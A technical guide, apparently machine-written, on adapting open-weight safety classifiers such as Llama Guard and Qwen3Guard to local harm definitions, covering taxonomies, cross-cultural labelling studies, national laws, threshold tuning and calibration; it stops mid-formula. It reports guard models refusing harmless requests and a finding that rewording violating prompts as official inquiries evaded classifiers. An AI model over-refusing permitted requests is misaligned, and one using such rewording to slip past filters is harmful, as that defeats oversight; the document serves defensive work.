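# Adapting an Inherited AI Safety Classifier to Local Definitions of Harm

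## What a deployer inherits with a safety classifier

A guard model, or safety classifier, is a program that labels the prompts sent to a language model, or the model's answers, as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models that return a short verdict, and they are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team have all released guard models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the classifier, and the deployer is the organisation that runs it in a product or service, often in a country whose languages, laws and norms differ from the developer's. The developer has to decide what counts as harm before training the classifier, and a deployer who downloads it inherits those decisions along with the weights.

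The classifier can work as an input filter, which checks the user's prompt before the language model receives it, or as an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. *PGuard* (2026) calls such filters external guards, in contrast to native guards, which use signals from inside the protected model. An external guard needs only the text, so a deployer can use it with almost any language model.

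A company that offers its model only through its own servers can run its filters there too. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control, so any filter it provides has to be distributed with the model. According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, none of the moderation services then available distinguished between the risk in what a user asks and the risk in what an AI answers. The paper also objected that each service enforced a fixed policy and that customers could not retrain the services because they could reach them only through an online interface. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) presents the later Llama Guard 3 as a foundation that others should configure for their own uses.

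### From conversation to verdict

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 3. The deployer's software fills it in afresh for every check:

1. A task instruction names the speaker whose messages the classifier should check, either "User" or "Agent" (the language model).
2. A list of unsafe content categories follows. Each has a code, from S1 upwards, and can carry a paragraph of explanation.
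3. Then comes the conversation. For a check on a prompt, the software must leave the answer out. For a check on an answer it must include the prompt as well, because the prompt supplies context.
4. The closing lines prescribe the output: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

Inan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two checks with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from the zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, and the second line of output is O3, the first version's code for Criminal Planning.

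The classifier also provides a numerical score for its printed verdict. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability for the first token of the verdict as the "unsafe" score. The deployer can treat content as unsafe whenever its score passes a chosen threshold. Software that reads only the printed word in effect uses a threshold of about one half.

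### Four places where the definition of harm is stored

The category list is the easiest part of an inherited safety classifier to find. In Llama Guard, it is plain text in the prompt, so a deployer can add or delete categories without retraining the model.

A deployer can read and edit the policy text under each heading as easily as the heading itself, and the text often matters more. In Llama Guard 3, the text under "Elections" covers only factual errors about electoral systems and processes, such as the time or place of voting, although the heading could suggest a ban on campaign talk. "Specialized Advice" covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which a health information service would presumably want to cut.

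The third thing a deployer inherits is the set of labelled training examples, though it usually sees little of them beyond a description. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues report 3,915 prompts under Criminal Planning but only 89 under Suicide & Self-Harm. A quarter of the whole set was used for testing, so whatever the written policy on self-harm, the model learned where to draw the line from a few dozen prompts and about as many responses. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports more than 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unannotated samples, with a small set of human labels as reference. Only further training can change what a classifier has learned from such data.

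The threshold is a single number outside the weights, so a deployer can change it freely if the classifier outputs a score. Qwen3Guard's generative version offers coarser control. It labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and the deployer chooses whether to count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The weights also partly determine how strict the classifier is. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the model more permissive, so that some borderline test items moved from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect to create the middle label, "controversial", which its report defines as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or vary between applications. The team trained two models on differently weighted samples from one half of the data, used them to label the other half, and marked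 an item as controversial where the two labels conflicted. This procedure records disagreement between two versions of one developer's classifier, and there is no particular reason why that should match what people in two countries disagree about.

### Three lists compared

Inan and colleagues called their six categories a sample taxonomy because no standard existed. Llama Guard 3 uses a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and adds a category for code interpreter abuse. The table lists both alongside Qwen3Guard's nine categories.

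| Subject | Llama Guard (2023) | Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Qwen3Guard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence & Hate | Violent Crimes | Violent |
| Hate | Violence & Hate | Hate | part of Unethical Acts |
| Weapons | Guns & Illegal Weapons | Indiscriminate Weapons; unlicensed firearms under Non-Violent Crimes | part of Violent |
| Drugs | Regulated or Controlled Substances | part of Non-Violent Crimes | part of Non-violent Illegal Acts |
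| Other crime | Criminal Planning | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-violent Illegal Acts |
| Sex | Sexual Content | Sexual Content; Sex Crimes; Child Exploitation | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts |
| Self-harm | Suicide & Self Harm | Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| Personal data | none | Privacy | Personally Identifiable Information |
| Copyright | none | Intellectual Property | Copyright Violation |
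| Reputation | none | Defamation | part of Unethical Acts |
| Politics | none | Elections | Politically Sensitive Topics |
| Professional advice | none | Specialized Advice | none |
| Attacks on the system | none | Code Interpreter Abuse | Jailbreak (prompts only) |

Categories with similar names can have quite different rules. Qwen3Guard's sexual category covers any sexual references featuring individuals, while Llama Guard 3's covers only depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts. Qwen3Guard's Unethical Acts category is very broad and includes insults, stereotypes and "injustice" as well as extremism. Llama Guard 3's hate policy lists caste as a protected characteristic, which is clearly useful in India and was missing from the first version of Llama Guard.

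The lists of harms also become outdated. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes ten weeks of work on the consortium's taxonomy and predicts that it will need frequent updates. Llama Guard 4, the successor model, still has the same fourteen Meta headings in its template.

Qwen3Guard's written definition of "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures, and they must be "demonstrably untrue" and liable to deceive people or harm society. This is much narrower than the heading, which suggests anything a government would rather not discuss. The classifier seems to follow the heading more than the definition. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models in Taiwan, examined the 21 safe prompts that Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged in strict mode and found that 18 concerned politics. Many were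 general discussion of public figures, with no harmful or manipulative intent. The sample is small, and strict mode inflates the count. Still, a deployer would not have predicted this pattern from the policy text alone, and it probably comes from the training labels.

### Fixed and policy-conditioned classifiers

A fixed-taxonomy classifier uses categories that its developer set in training and did not intend to be changed in use. A policy-conditioned classifier receives the deployer's policy as part of its input and is meant to judge by it. A fixed-taxonomy classifier may still list its categories in its prompt, so the list alone does not identify the type. Qwen3Guard's instructions contain such a list, but the SingGuard Team's *SingGuard* (2026) counts it among the guards with a fixed label set. *OwlSight* (2026) compared four guard models on custom criteria. It gave the criteria to three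 of them through their own interfaces but ran Qwen3Guard on its built-in taxonomy.

Most of the notable recent releases are policy-conditioned. OpenAI set the pattern in October 2025 with two models that reason about whatever policy the deployer writes (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from August 2026, takes the policy as a yes/no question and returns a continuous score. Two small models that followed in October 2026 score several categories in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents PolicyLM-1.7B as fast enough for live chat, and Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announces an open-weight model that takes criteria in plain language. Ant Group's SingGuard and the 4-billion-parameter guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) are also policy-conditioned.

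Several models come with built-in definitions of harm but also accept the deployer's own. Llama Guard 4 uses its own taxonomy unless the deployer overrides it in the prompt, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did with the rules of the social network Bluesky. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) has a standard taxonomy mode and a custom policy mode. IBM's Granite Guardian combines built-in criteria with the user's own, although Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* lists English as the only supported language and advises testing custom criteria before production. Among new models with fixed definitions, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) probably has the most elaborate taxonomy. It is a written "constitution" with 2,940 subcategories, from which its makers generated the training data.

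Policy-conditioning lets a deployer change some of what it inherits from a classifier's developer, but not all of it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories is correct, which is a fair point, though Mistral has an adaptable model to promote. But Mistral also chose how strict the training data should be for each source, with strict settings for attempts to trick a model and lenient ones for data on answer quality, and the deployer inherits those settings in the weights. The deployer also becomes responsible for gaps in the policy. The SingGuard Team notes that its model may label a risk safe if the active policy does not cover it.

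### Counting the errors

Suppose that a deployer collects 1,000 prompts, has local reviewers label 100 of them unsafe, and runs the classifier on all of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items the classifier catches, here 80/100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of safe items it wrongly flags, 45/900 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 80/125 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 0.71. It falls sharply if either is low.

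All four figures are for a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed prompts but also flag more of the 855 harmless ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. An AUPRC of 1 means that every unsafe item scores above every safe one.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe content is. If the same classifier screened 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were unsafe, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, it would flag 80 unsafe prompts and 495 safe ones, and precision would drop to 0.14. A developer's precision figure from a test set with many unsafe prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where nearly everyone asks about homework.

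A single figure, such as precision, can also mislead. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on a different guard from the 4-billion-parameter one, tested the largest Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a test of custom rules. Precision was 100 per cent but recall was only 2.25 per cent, giving an F1 of 4.4 per cent. Everything the classifier flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly every violation of rules outside its taxonomy.

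Each of these measures needs labelled test items, and the labels reflect someone's definition of harm. The first Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts that Meta's staff had labelled, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with its own definition of toxicity. The sets also differ in difficulty, so the definitions cannot explain the whole drop. For Llama Guard 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a recall of 0.931 on English answers and 0.805 on multilingual ones, with false positive rates of 0.040 and 0.033. These results are good by Meta's definition of harm, but a deployer with a different definition has to measure again.

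### What the classifier leaves untouched

The language model behind the classifier has its own safety training, which changes to the classifier don't affect. In Meta's tests with the largest Llama 3 model, using Llama Guard 3 on both input and output reduced violations in English by 86 per cent compared with the language model alone, but increased refusals of harmless requests by 102 per cent. The corresponding figures were 71 and 62 per cent in Hindi, and 51 and 39 per cent in Thai. Because the language model already refused some harmless requests without the classifier, a deployer who loosens the classifier, or switches it off for one category, can remove only the refusals that the classifier added.

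A deployer can change what the classifier itself treats as harmful in four ways. Moving the threshold makes verdicts stricter or more lenient without changing the definitions. Rewriting the policy changes the categories and their definitions, but helps only to the extent that the model follows the written policy. Retraining on local examples changes the judgements stored in the model's weights. Replacing the classifier with one built on a local taxonomy gives the deployer control of the categories, definitions, examples and threshold, but the deployer also has to produce them.

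## How definitions of harm differ between countries

When the classifier and local reviewers disagree about an item, the deployer needs to know why before choosing among these four changes. The classifier may have no category for the harm, or it may have the category but define its boundary differently. It may also have a rule that local people accept but fail to recognise a violation expressed in the way they speak.

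### Three kinds of mismatch

Developers' harm categories often leave out customs. At Songkran, the new year festival, the ritual Buddhist bathing comes at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so instructions that are right for Myanmar are inappropriate in Thailand (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, *SEA-Guard*, 2026). None of the three harm lists compared above has a heading for breaches of religious custom. Many people would consider such a breach bad manners rather than harm, and a deployer who does consider it a harm has to add a category.

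*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same group, suggests how much such gaps matter. The team listed things that people should not do in each of seven Southeast Asian countries, then wrote prompts that asked a language model to encourage these acts, explain how to do them or present them as good practice. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC was 0.939 on general English prompts and 0.567 on these, which were also in English. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored only 0.652 on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.973 on prompts that native speakers had written about local topics, so unfamiliar subject matter was probably not the main problem. The most likely explanation is that Llama Guard 3 has no rule against breaking these customs. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the team counted many borderline prompts as safe, and AUPRC tends to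 fall when unsafe items are rarer.

Nearly every taxonomy includes hate, but people disagree about what counts as hate. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in five countries to label the same posts. One post from Singapore complained that Malays were sanctimonious. Most annotators in Australia and Britain labeled it hate, but most in Singapore did not. The deployer has to handle such differences by moving the threshold, rewording the policy or retraining on local labels, because a new category would not help. The same probably applies to Qwen3Guard's false alarms over Taiwanese politics.

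Another post in the same dataset contained an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hate, while majorities in the United States and Singapore did not, presumably because many annotators there did not know the word. If a classifier has never learned a slur, rewording its rule against slurs does little, so the deployer has to supply the vocabulary, usually as training examples.

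A deployer can check whether a disagreement comes from the classifier's errors or the developer's policy by asking local reviewers to apply the written policy to the disputed items, even if they disagree with it. If they find violations that the classifier missed, the classifier is failing to recognize content that the policy covers. If their labels match the classifier's but they object to the result, the policy conflicts with local norms.

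### When several countries label the same content

Lee and colleagues' CREHate dataset has 1,580 English posts: 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and 600 gathered from Reddit and YouTube for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. The 1,061 annotators came from those four countries and the United States. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2 per cent of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 per cent on average, from a low of 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to a high of 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain.

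Most of the disagreement between countries would appear even if annotators were not grouped by nationality. For each post, the team also drew two random groups of five from all 25 annotations, ignoring nationality. These mixed groups disagreed on about 19 per cent of posts, compared with about 21 per cent for an average pair of countries. Nationality clearly matters for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed on 26 per cent of posts, far more than chance would produce.

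Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts for likely causes of the disagreement. They attributed 44.3 per cent of it to ambiguity in the post, most often sarcasm, and 37.5 per cent to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. Recognising sarcasm also depends partly on culture, but an annotator who misses it doesn't necessarily define hate differently.

CREHate also hints that a model's default definition of harm may be closer to the American one than to Singapore's. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6 per cent of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7 per cent. The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed (95.3 against 87.1 per cent), so noisier labels from Singapore do not explain it. Adding "in Singapore" to the question did not bring the model closer to Singapore's labels.

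A larger study, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), covers many more countries but measures offensiveness, a looser concept than hate. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale, and each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings per region. One comment asked whether American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American samples found it offensive on balance, while those from Oceania, the Chinese cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. That split would have been hard to guess in advance, which is a good reason to collect local labels instead of relying on a consultant's idea of a culture.

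Countries also differ in how readily people take offence. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports average offensiveness scores above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. The regional differences persisted after the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status.

### Disagreement within countries

In D3CODE, people from the same region barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others. These figures exaggerate everyday disagreement, because Davani and colleagues picked half of the comments from those that had divided earlier annotators. Lee and colleagues gave their annotators a definition and examples and asked for a yes or no. Agreement within countries was higher, from 0.34 in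 Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Clear instructions probably account for some of the difference, so a clearly written policy may help annotators agree.

Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by their answers to a moral values questionnaire. Agreement within one of the six groups was 0.18, higher than in any region, but in two others it was below 0.10. Agreement was low whether participants were grouped by region or by moral values.

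The most careful estimate of the effect of culture comes from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, in which Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets, including CREHate and D3CODE. Of the 1,062 candidates they found, only these eight recorded both where raters came from and who they were. They fitted statistical models that separate differences between items from differences between raters, then added each rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history. This reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5 per cent on average, so most of that variation has other causes. The reduction ranged from 0.4 per cent in CREHate to 18.4 per cent in a set of stereotype ratings for generated images. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone still improved the predictions after the models included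 age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

Cultures can split sharply on some items even when the average effect is small. To count these items, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or more secular and whether they put survival or self-expression first. They called an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. About 10 per cent of items met this test in most of the datasets. One was a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

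The 10 per cent figure is rough. It uses a "more likely than not" cut-off, and a stricter one lowers it to about 3 per cent. It also excludes items that raters in only one quadrant find harmless, which a classifier with foreign standards would wrongly flag there. In D3CODE, 289 of the 485 sensitive items were unsafe only according to raters in the quadrant that combines traditional and survival values, so a classifier trained on ratings from elsewhere would miss more harm there than in the other three quadrants.

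A single national taxonomy can correct the items on which a country's majority differs from the developer's, but many of that country's residents will still think it is wrong. Communities within a country also differ in some ways. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in three of Singapore's languages and found that the targets differed by language, while the framing of the hostility was largely shared. A deployer in Singapore would therefore need one rule against hate, with separate examples for each language.

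### Legal contrasts

Laws on speech differ widely between countries. *HatePRISM* (2025) compared 14 countries and found no common definition of hate speech. Only 43 per cent of them had a specific definition for hate speech online. The United States protects hate speech as free expression.

The table compares three national laws with the written categories of two guard models to show how much of each law the categories cover. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes people who publicly deny the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets three to fifteen years in prison for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. Singapore's Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act allows the government to issue restraining orders against people who stir up hostility between religious groups.

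| Conduct | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial (Germany) | No explicit rule; Hate applies if the text also attacks a group | False claims about history, under Politically Sensitive Topics |
| Insulting the monarch (Thailand) | Defamation, but only for false statements | Insults to anyone, under Unethical Acts |
| Stirring up religious hostility (Singapore) | Hate, for attacks on people because of their religion | Hate and insults, under Unethical Acts |

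The German case is the easiest to fix by adding a sentence to the policy, and Qwen3Guard nominally covers it already. Singapore's law mostly overlaps with the existing hate categories, but they don't cover mocking a religion without attacking its followers. The Thai case is the hardest because Llama Guard 3's categories provide no basis for flagging an insult that makes no factual claim, and neither model gives a king more protection than anyone else.

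A Thai deployer who adds a rule on the monarchy then has to decide what counts as an insult, and local people disagree about this despite the law. Tasawong and colleagues note in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that insulting the royal family has legal consequences but that criticism is not itself illegal. Their annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe, and the team created a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority.

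In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to test legal coverage on a larger scale. They used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then generated prompts that break those rules. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 34 per cent of the plainest violations, and the largest Qwen3Guard caught 44 per cent. When the prompts were rewritten as official-sounding inquiries with local detail, these rates fell to 3 and 4 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94 per cent of the plainest violations and 72 per cent of the rewritten ones, but it received the relevant rule with each prompt.

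These figures overstate the legal gap in content moderation because some of the extracted rules concern how companies must develop and deploy AI. Zhao and colleagues turned those rules into text scenarios, but Llama Guard was not trained to enforce them. Still, recall below one half on the plain prompts suggests that a deployer cannot assume a general harm list covers local regulation.

### How much is shared

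There is a reasonable case for leaving most of the taxonomy unchanged and focusing local work on politics, religion, sex and insults. Hardly any country wants a chatbot to produce child sexual abuse material or help someone make a nerve agent, so a deployer gains little from writing local versions of those rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, starts from the opposite premise, that what counts as safe depends on the culture.

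The labelling studies above can't settle this, because they mostly tested offensive speech and conversation, where variation is most likely. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about a wider range of harms. They asked how large a fine someone should pay for each kind of harmful post, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. They used the answers to rank 66 kinds of harm by severity in each country.

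Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the ranking. Every country's top six included at least one harm to vulnerable groups such as children, and mass-scale harms such as terrorism made up most of the six. Clickbait ranked last or second last in every country. Countries agreed much less about the middle, and for 18 of the 66 harms the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart.

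This supports the idea of a shared core, but its boundaries are less certain than the headings suggest. Countries' rankings of "minor sexualization" differed by as much as 45 places, tied for the widest gap in the survey, and their rankings of graphic violence involving child abuse differed by as much as 35. Countries agree that child exploitation imagery is among the worst things online, but that agreement evidently does not extend to all related content. Still, a low rank does not mean that people want the content allowed. The list of harms also came from the platforms' own rules, so the survey could not detect harms that no platform's rules covered.

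*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the core of harms that countries agree on. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts for its dataset, which labels each harm as global or local. A harm was global if people across the world would recognise it, and local if a reader needed cultural or historical knowledge to understand it. A Spanish prompt about suicide counted as global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not be educated counted as local, because the reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group shut out of schooling. Of the 7,419 prompts, 66 per cent were global and 34 per cent local. The local share ranged from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino.

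Those shares reflect what the writers thought of when given a list of categories, so they are weak evidence about real traffic. They probably also understate how many rules countries share. The Badjao prompt, for example, breaks an ordinary rule against discrimination that most countries would accept, and only the knowledge needed to apply it is local.

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a language model on global and local examples separately. Training on only global examples reduced harmful answers to local prompts by 59.3 per cent, and training on only local examples reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8 per cent. Such large reductions would be surprising if local harms rested on entirely different principles. The result is at best weak evidence about guard models, because the experiment trained a language model to answer safely, GPT-4 judged the answers, and ordinary conversation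 made up 85 per cent of the training data.

Results from South Asia point weakly in the same direction. *IndicSafe* (2026) has separate categories for gender and caste discrimination and for religious provocation. It compared GPT-4o's safety judgements with those of human annotators. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 on harmful instructions, 0.61 on gender and caste discrimination, and 0.61 on political manipulation.

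A classifier can fail to apply even an undisputed rule if it lacks local knowledge. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that translated English benchmarks do not adequately represent culturally rooted harms. It cites a case in Hausa, a West African language, in which a language model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The rule against recommending poison doesn't need to change for Nigeria, but a classifier can apply it only if it can identify the product as poisonous.

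## Moving the decision threshold

Moving the threshold takes the least work of the four changes. The deployer doesn't have to train a model or write a policy, but does need a score for every message and a set of messages that local reviewers have labelled.

### Reading the score

The probabilities that a guard model assigns to possible next tokens come from numbers called logits, one for each token. Two of these matter for the verdict: *u*, the logit for "unsafe", and *s*, the logit for "safe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ignore all other tokens and turn the two logits into a probability that the content is unsafe:

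*p* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *u* − *s*

If *d* is 2.2, for example, *p* is 0.90. When software returns only the probability of the token the model wrote, *TWGuard* uses that probability if the token is "unsafe" and one minus that probability if it is "safe".

Moving the threshold is easy with Llama Guard, whose first token is its verdict. Other guard models, including Qwen3Guard, first print a field name such as "Safety:", so the deployer can instead read the logits at the later step where the model chooses the label. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a guard platform with an adjustable threshold, argues that such models cannot be thresholded because their first-token logits carry no meaning. It is right about the first token, but Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tuned thresholds for Qwen3Guard using the logits of the label token.

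A model that reasons before giving its verdict may leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one such guard for text and images and found 99.8 per cent of its scores at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. This is one model, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons first, so a deployer should plot its scores before planning to adjust its threshold.

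### Choosing a threshold on local examples

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw messages from the service's own traffic and have local reviewers label them under the local definition of harm.
2. Score every message, then split the messages into a selection set and a test set.
3. Compute recall and false positive rate on the selection set at each candidate threshold, and choose one.
4. Measure the chosen threshold once on the test set.

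Step 3 needs a criterion for choosing the threshold. Ding and colleagues try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1, but this can fail badly if the selection set has too many unsafe examples. In the strict setting of their benchmark, FlexBench, half of the prompts count as unsafe. Flagging every prompt there gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.67 per cent. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 48.28 per cent with its default verdicts and exactly 66.67 per cent after tuning, so the tuned classifier almost certainly flagged every prompt. If a share *π* of the examples is unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*), and a deployer should compare any tuned result with that figure. With 1 per cent unsafe, it is only 2 per cent, so flagging everything is much less likely to get the highest F1 on a selection set with a realistic mix.

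A limit on false alarms is usually a safer criterion. The deployer sets the threshold so that only a share *q* of the safe examples score above it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with *m* safe examples, the true false positive rate is then at most

*q* + √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*))

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, which is more than most services could tolerate. The bound is so loose because it covers all possible thresholds at once. It also places no limit on the share of unsafe messages that get through.

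### From a test set to real traffic

*TWGuard*, the Taiwanese study, tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 local prompts, of which 20 per cent were unsafe. Recall was 0.564 and the false positive rate was 0.026. The table applies the same two rates to a service that receives 100,000 messages, 1 per cent of them unsafe.

| | Test set | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 133 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 75 | 564 |
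| Unsafe and missed | 58 | 436 |
| Safe messages | 532 | 99,000 |
| Safe but flagged | 14 | 2,574 |
| Precision | 84% | 18% |

As in the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, precision falls only because unsafe messages are rarer. In general, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is

(recall / false positive rate) × (unsafe messages / safe messages)

The first factor here is about 21.7. Multiplying it by 1/4 gives 5.4 correct flags per false alarm on the test set, and multiplying it by 1/99 gives 0.22 in the service.

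Reviewers who check everything the classifier flags will read 3,138 messages to find 564 unsafe ones. For half of the flagged messages to be unsafe at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.57 per cent. Raising the threshold can achieve that rate, but it also lowers recall, and measuring that loss requires local labels. If 7 per cent of messages were unsafe, which is about the share in the larger Taiwanese collection behind the test set, precision would be 62 per cent at the current threshold.

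### How many local examples are enough

If the true false positive rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* safe messages is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*r*. A deployer who tests 300 safe messages and sees no false alarm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent takes 1,500 safe messages without a false alarm. A single false alarm among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, so it is wise to label more than the minimum.

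Even the Taiwanese test set leaves the false positive rate quite uncertain. The classifier raised 14 false alarms on 532 safe prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 4.4 per cent. For the service in the table, precision could then be anywhere from about 11 to 28 per cent, even if the recall figure were exact.

These calculations assume that the deployer fixed the threshold before looking at the test labels. Using those labels to choose the best of many thresholds makes the chosen one look better than it is. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by fixing the list of candidates beforehand and computing error bounds that hold for all of them together. It uses 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images. A simple correction of this kind for 20 candidate thresholds would raise the requirement from 300 clean safe messages to about 600.

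Recall takes much more labelling to measure because it needs unsafe examples. To estimate it to within five percentage points, a deployer needs up to about 380 unsafe messages, which means labelling about 38,000 randomly chosen messages if 1 per cent are unsafe. Labelling only high-scoring messages would save most of this work but would leave out the harmful messages that the classifier misses. A reasonable compromise is to label many high-scoring messages and a smaller random sample of low-scoring ones, then weight each group by its share of traffic.

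All these guarantees hold only if future messages resemble the labelled ones. An election or a new slang term can change the messages within days, so the deployer has to keep labelling a small sample after launch.

### Calibrating the scores

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the messages that it scores at 0.9 are unsafe. A deployer needs this property to calculate a threshold from the losses that errors cause, but not to pick one by testing it on labelled traffic. Flagging a message is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that it is unsafe, exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, but only if a score of 0.1 means a 10 per cent chance that the message is unsafe.

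Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. The lowest average errors were 14.4 per cent on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4 per cent on answers, for MD-Judge. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1 per cent on prompts and 24.0 per cent on answers. Most of the models were overconfident, and on one large set of prompts, more than half of Llama Guard 3's predictions had a confidence above 90 per cent.

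A classifier can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to trick language models, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent but a calibration error of 34.9 per cent. Llama Guard 3's calibration error varied with the language model that had written the answers, from 17.1 per cent for Qwen to 36.5 per cent for Koala, though each sample had only about 60 answers. A deployer who switches language models should therefore check the threshold again.

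Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides the logit difference by a single number *T*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

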